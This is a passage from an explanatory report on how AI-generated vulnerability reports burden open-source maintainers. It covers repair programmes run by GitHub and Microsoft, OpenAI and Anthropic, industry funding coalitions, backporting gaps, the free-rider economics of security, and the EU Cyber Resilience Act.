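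Afroz and colleagues come closest to recording people stepping back. They quote an email to a mailing list for open-source mentors, which said that several groups within the Python community were "taking the year off due to burnout". The groups were taking a break from mentoring newcomers and may have kept maintaining their software. Afroz and colleagues also argue that projects that shut out newcomers will eventually run short of maintainers, and that this shortage will weaken all the software that depends on those projects. Earlier research on how volunteers become maintainers supports the prediction of a shortage. But they assume the effect on dependent software, because their data stop at the end of 2025 and don't count maintainers who left or measure harm to users.

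None of the four studies traces a flaw from an unread report to a break-in, or compares attacks on the users of overloaded projects with attacks on the users of similar projects whose maintainers had time to spare. The xz Utils attack shows that a maintainer's exhaustion can put users in danger, but it began before AI-written reports existed, and the attacker deliberately added to the pressure on the maintainer.

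Researchers could start with existing data. Of the 396 AI-found bugs that Liu and colleagues identified, about 247 never received a clear verdict. Researchers could test how many of those were real and how many of the real ones were security flaws. Because the reports are public and attackers can read them, they could also check whether anyone exploited the flaws while the reports went unanswered.

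## Who repairs shared software, and who pays

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a pilot meant to send maintainers fewer reports and more help with repairs. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. OpenAI, Anthropic and several industry coalitions run programmes with similar aims. AI companies' own figures show that their models find flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them.

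### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

The pilot covered the AI agent program AutoGPT, the web server Caddy, the web framework Express, FastMCP (which connects AI models to other software), the image processor ImageMagick and the Java networking library Netty. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes four stages:

1. A Microsoft security model scanned the projects' code.
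2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that the remaining flaws were real and worked out how to fix them.
4. The team sent private reports to the maintainers.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most 5% of the findings reached a maintainer. The rest presumably included many duplicates and mistakes, but the filtering may also have removed some real flaws.

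By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in official releases. They may have rejected some of the other 44 reports or not yet reached them.

The researchers spent about two days on average checking each project, or 12 days in total. That is about one hour of work per report if one person checked each project, and nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on every project. Maintainers would otherwise have had to do much of this checking themselves. An ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organisers that just reading and understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that reports with a checked fix were much quicker to deal with. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now repairing flaws rather than finding them, and that repairs depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

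The six projects may have been better prepared than most, because all came from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund. The fund gives each project $10,000 and a three-week security course, followed by checks, and has supported 188 projects, according to a summary by Plushcap. At that rate the grants would total about $1.9 million. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) lists American Express, Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft among the fund's backers.

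Microsoft also used the pilot's system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes from the 59 reports, a slightly higher share than in the pilot. But the kernel has far more developers than an ordinary library.

### Patch the Planet and Project Glasswing

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, in which Calif found a working attack on PHP, began in June 2026. OpenAI supplies the AI models, and Trail of Bits supplies security engineers. Each selected project gets six months of ChatGPT Pro and an engineer for a week. OpenAI says that Trail of Bits engineers checked every security finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer.

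In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, of which maintainers merged 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). These included new tests and features as well as security fixes. A later tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. The engineers had written patches for 679 of the issues, and maintainers had merged 472.

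About two-thirds of the issues still had no patch, even with paid engineers helping. "It will take us a while to get through them all," one maintainer wrote. The published comments are almost entirely favourable, and several maintainers contrast the reports with the AI slop they usually receive. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they don't show how often its help disappointed people.

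Trail of Bits found that AI models rate every flaw as critical unless they have guidance on severity. Security documentation from pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced false alarms because it told the model what pyca considered a threat. Other projects could write similar documents without a sponsor, although someone would have to find the time.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. In the first month, they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects.

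By 2 November those open-source scans had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

The 94% figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers may also define a vulnerability more strictly, as the curl team did when it assessed Anthropic's November batch.

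| Programme | Projects | Reported | Repaired in the project's code | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 6 | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft's Linux work | 1 | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| Patch the Planet | 72 | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The programmes with more human help per project have higher repair rates, but the comparison is rough. Trail of Bits counts "issues", which can include ordinary bugs, while Anthropic counts vulnerabilities. The organisers also chose different projects and sent reports at different times. A fairer test would assign similar projects at random to receive bare reports or checked reports with fixes.

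By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that it was probably missing some patches, but acknowledged that it was adding to the load on overworked maintainers. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws it had reported across all severities. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, and new reports kept arriving, but the rate in May was evidently not low just because the reports were recent.

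Companies have repaired their own code faster than open-source projects have. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who makes the repairs. A company can tell its own programmers to fix a flaw, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

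Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and its disclosure policy is to try to match its pace to what they can handle. But slower reporting leaves more flaws unrepaired. According to Anthropic's November figures, more than 28,000 possible flaws had neither gone to an outside firm for review nor reached a maintainer. Many may be false alarms or duplicates. *About this dashboard* explains that Anthropic lowered some of its totals that month because many of its reports described the same flaws. Attackers with similar models could still find the real flaws.

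### Industry coalitions

In August the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said their security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists five industry efforts that began between May and July 2026 to deal with such increases:

- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat;
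- Athena, from the software security company Chainguard;
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation;
- the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, from a Linux Foundation group for the financial industry;
- the Open Secure AI Alliance, from Nvidia.

Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". A bank can usually replace or switch off a vulnerable library, but repairing it requires someone who knows the code.

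Lightwell has by far the largest known budget, at $5 billion. It focuses on open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use, and Red Hat already earns money by supporting open-source software for businesses, so the budget is not comparable to a grant for volunteers. An important library that few of those customers use may get no help. Many other people could still benefit if Red Hat sends its fixes back to the original projects.

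In July, the US government announced its own programme, Gold Eagle, to set up a central clearing house for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The programme would involve CISA, the Treasury, the Defense Department and private companies. A clearing house could reduce the duplicate reports that Linus Torvalds complained about, but repairs would still require people who understand the particular library well enough to fix it.

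### What the money buys

Sponsors provide much of their support as credits for their own services. Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). The grants will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs and designing software that avoids whole classes of attack. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million for GitHub's own fund, in cash and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

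Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but they can't replace a maintainer's salary, and they probably cost the sponsor less than their face value. In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI reports that its models confirmed 948 Linux flaws and wrote patches for them at an API cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Assuming one hour of review per patch, a kernel developer would need nearly 24 working weeks to review them all.

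Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem." He expected OpenSSF to help more directly by supporting projects that sort and process reports for maintainers.

Some sponsors, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also sell access to AI models that can find vulnerabilities, including to people who use them to send maintainers bad reports. The pilot was also an advertisement, because Microsoft announced a successor to the pilot's model on the day GitHub published the results and plans to offer it only inside its own security products, including MDASH, according to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026).

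The repairs are still just as useful, since ImageMagick's users are safer whoever paid for the work. It is reasonable to expect companies whose products add to maintainers' workload to help with it. But these companies have a commercial reason to publicise how many flaws their models find and to pay for more scanning, even where a project needs another reviewer. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, notes that Anthropic's OSS Scanner is free and sends proposed fixes with its reports, but curl's maintainers still had to write many fixes themselves.

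### Where a fix can stop

When the pilot's count ended, 41 of the 55 fixes had not reached an official release. Programmers usually fix a flaw first in a project's main branch, the copy of the code from which they develop future versions. Most users run a released version, so they remain vulnerable until the maintainers publish one that includes the fix.

Published counts don't always distinguish between patches that have been merged and patches that have been released. Anthropic's dashboard defines a patched flaw as one for which maintainers have created and released a fix, while its glossary says only that a patch has "landed". A patch can land in the main branch weeks before a release.

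Many projects also support older versions for people who can't easily move to the newest one. Maintainers have to backport each security fix, which means applying it to those versions separately. The older code may differ enough that the same change doesn't work, so someone has to adapt the fix and test it.

Roi Nisimi of the cloud security company Orca Security found popular projects that had fixed serious flaws in their main branches but not in released versions, including the latest ones. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability but had not carried the fix over to those versions. This work, called backporting, is mostly manual, partly because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to concentrate on new features. Some projects had tools to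 automate it but didn't use them, or the tools failed.

Nisimi said that the results were "in the thousands" but did not say how many had been confirmed by maintainers. Some may concern versions that a project no longer supports or that never contained the faulty code. The confirmed cases could still be more dangerous than ordinary unpatched flaws, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the public fix while users have no fixed release to install.

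Money can determine whether old versions get fixed. Stenberg backported curl's October fixes for customers who pay for support. A volunteer project may have no such customers and little reason to spend free time fixing an old version.

After maintainers release a fix, a Linux distributor may still need to adapt it for its own version of the software. A company that has built the library into a product has to update the product, and then the owner of each computer has to install the update. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 people who work on security for companies and open-source projects. The most common reason for postponing a fix was fear of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%).

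Among teams with a dedicated role for AI security, 43% fixed most new alerts immediately, compared with 23% of teams without one. The teams with the role may have differed in other ways, such as having more money. AI coding tools may also be adding to the work, since 60% of respondents said these tools had increased the number of outside dependencies in their software. Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. ActiveState sells vetted open-source components, which the article recommends.

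### Why companies pay too little

Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same library, and that a $100,000 security review would save each company $1,000 in expected losses and its customers another $2,000. The review would prevent $3 million in expected losses, but no company would spend $100,000 to save itself $1,000.

Each company would prefer to let another one pay, which economists call free riding. A coalition can solve this problem. If all 1,000 companies contribute $100 each, every company gains ten times what it paid.

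If the review costs $1.5 million, even a perfectly organised coalition would have no financial reason to pay for it. The review would still prevent $3 million of harm, but only $1 million of that would fall on the companies, and the rest would fall on their customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. For example, the tax firm whose clients' records turned up on the Bissa scanner server did not bear the full cost of losing that data.

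Companies bear some of these costs through lawsuits, lost business and repairs, so they have some incentive to protect customers. But a customer often can't tell which company leaked a password, and few customers can judge a company's dependencies before buying from it.

In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, an article for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin (2026) argues that corporations should give open-source projects both money and people. Quintin describes PHP as the work of a few volunteers in their free time, although the PHP Foundation pays some developers. Quintin is probably right that projects need both, since new staff need salaries and even a funded project needs time to find or train someone who understands the code. But if donations are voluntary, each corporation still has an incentive to let others pay.

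### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their products, including the open-source components inside them. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers have until 11 December 2027 to comply with most of its requirements. They must:

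- assess the product's security risks and design it to meet the Act's requirements;
- take reasonable care when choosing other people's components;
- keep a software bill of materials that lists at least the direct dependencies;
- repair vulnerabilities and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years;
- tell a component's maintainers about any vulnerability they find in it, and share the fix if they write one.

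The most serious violations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The minimum bill of materials is fairly weak because it has to list only direct dependencies. Most packages affected by Log4Shell depended on Log4j only through other packages, so such a list would not have shown it. Manufacturers still have to deal with vulnerabilities in components they haven't listed, which gives them a reason to keep a fuller list.

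The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents on a similar timetable, with a month for the final report. Because the duty begins with known exploitation, the existence of the PHP flaws did not by itself require anyone to report them during their embargo.

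Open-source foundations feared that early drafts of the Act could make them legally responsible as manufacturers for software they gave away. Lawmakers responded by creating a category called open-source software stewards, which covers organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, is a likely example.

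Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that they help develop the software. Regulators can't fine them for breaking the Act. People who only contribute code to someone else's project, or who publish their own without any commercial activity, generally have no duties under the Act.

The best argument for the Act is that voluntary funding does not account for the harm to customers. Manufacturers earn money from the products, know which components they use and can include the cost of repairs in the price. The duty to share fixes could also reduce free riding, since a company that repairs a library for its own product has to offer the repair to the library's other users.

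The Act could nevertheless create more work for maintainers. A manufacturer checking its components may begin by sending each maintainer a questionnaire. Even without the Act, a large company that had never paid Stenberg asked him in January 2022 to answer questions about Log4j within 24 hours, although curl does not use Log4j. The Act does not oblige a volunteer to answer such questions, but reading and refusing them takes time. Hundreds of manufacturers that use the same library could also report the same flaw, each with a slightly different fix.

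Some security experts object to the 24-hour deadline because it requires companies to tell governments about flaws before a patch exists. A leak from the reporting system could help more attackers, and a government might use the information for spying. The Act limits the risk somewhat by covering only flaws that attackers already exploit, and it lets authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. Even so, a flaw that only one group is exploiting could do far more damage if a leak revealed it to other criminals.

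The Act also does not cover many of the bystanders in the cases above, because it regulates products and most ordinary websites are not products. cPanel's maker would probably have to comply for the software it sells in the EU, but a town council would not have to just for running a website. Other EU laws, on data protection and the security of essential services, cover some of the bystanders it leaves out.

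The Act's effect on maintainers will depend largely on whether manufacturers send finished repairs or just questions and reports. The Act does not require manufacturers to pay the maintainers of free components. A company can meet its duty to share by repairing its own copy and sending the patch to the project, but a volunteer still has to review the patch, publish it and backport it to older versions.
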